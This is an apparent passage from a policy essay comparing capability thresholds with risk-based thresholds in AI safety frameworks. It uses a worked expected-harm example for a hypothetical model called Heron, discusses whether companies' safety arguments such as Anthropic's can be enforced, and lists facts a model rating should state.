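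### Thresholds on risk itself

Some critics would go further and base the threshold on the harm society is trying to avoid. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* says that companies typically estimate only what models can do "rather than estimating actual risks". The European code moves toward this approach by requiring developers who sign it to estimate the probability and severity of harm, either in numbers or with a word such as "moderate".

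Suppose that 20 people a year seriously try to make a deadly pathogen. Each has a 0.1% chance of success without Heron and a 0.5% chance with it, and a successful attack kills 10,000 people on average. Heron then adds 20 × 0.004 × 10,000 = 800 expected deaths a year. If safeguards prevent 99% of these deaths, 8 a year remain. A developer with a limit of 10 expected deaths a year could release Heron with its safeguards but not without them.

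With a threshold of this kind, the choice between the readings would matter much less. If the developer thought there was only a 30% chance that Heron could help this much, it would multiply 800 by 0.3 and get 240, without having to decide whether a 30% chance counted as "reached". It could also include methods that users might discover later, by estimating the probability that they would discover them in the coming year.

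Nobody knows the inputs. If anywhere from 2 to 200 people might try, and Heron's help could add from 0.1 to 1 percentage point to their chance of success, the estimated deaths after safeguards range from 0.2 to 200. That range is far too wide to compare with a limit of 10. A company eager to release could choose inputs that put the estimate below the limit and still appear rigorous.

Such estimates are better used to help decide where to set the capability thresholds. In the example, the developer would learn that its decision depends heavily on how many people try, which no test of Heron can measure. The European code allows this, since it requires tiers to describe capabilities but lets them include risk estimates too.

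### Can anyone enforce an argument?

The great advantage of a capability threshold over an argument is that it can stop a company that would rather continue. People who want to continue can usually write an argument for doing so. Anthropic concedes that "one actor's view of what constitutes good risk assessment" may differ greatly from another's. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy have the final say on whether a risk report is adequate. An outside firm is to check roughly once a year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right, so a weak argument could pass.

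But lines are enforceable only when everyone can tell where they are, and the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute shows how hard that can be. A long report at least contains many small claims that someone can check, such as which models it covers and which safeguards were running on a given date. Deciding whether help to a novice is "meaningful" requires judgment that checking whether a filter ran on a conversation does not. Anthropic also promises to follow the practices a report describes or to disclose the difference.

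Companies can keep firm lines for things they can measure, such as whether a security control is in place before a training run, and use arguments for the rest. Anthropic moved too far from firm lines when it treated the safeguards for its AI research threshold as public goals instead of commitments. Readers of its next risk report can find out whether Anthropic met those goals, but they can't hold the company to them.

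### What an unambiguous rating would state

Developers would clear up much of the confusion by attaching five facts to each rating. The table shows how Heron's developer might state them and how OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra compares.

| The rating should state | Heron | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| The version tested and who has access to it | The January version, available only online | Separate results for standard and vetted access |
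| The elicitation used | Five scaffolds and $100,000 of testing | Tools and numbers of attempts, and hours for the main attacks |
| The standard of proof | Probably below the danger mark for criminals with $10,000, but not certainly | A finding in cybersecurity and a precaution in biology, though the summary says Astra "reaches" both levels |
| The period covered | Until next January | No end date under OpenAI's framework, which promises new assessments "as needed" |
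| What would reopen it | A new method worth more than 4 points, fine-tuning by customers, or theft of the weights | Laboratory studies, for the biology rating, and changes in access, under the framework |

Astra's card covers elicitation well enough that an expert could learn roughly how much effort the main attacks took. It is weaker on the standard of proof. OpenAI could fix this by writing in the summary that it "treats" Astra as High in biology. OpenAI could also give each rating an end date, perhaps six months away. The European code generally requires a new report that often on a developer's most capable models if they have changed.
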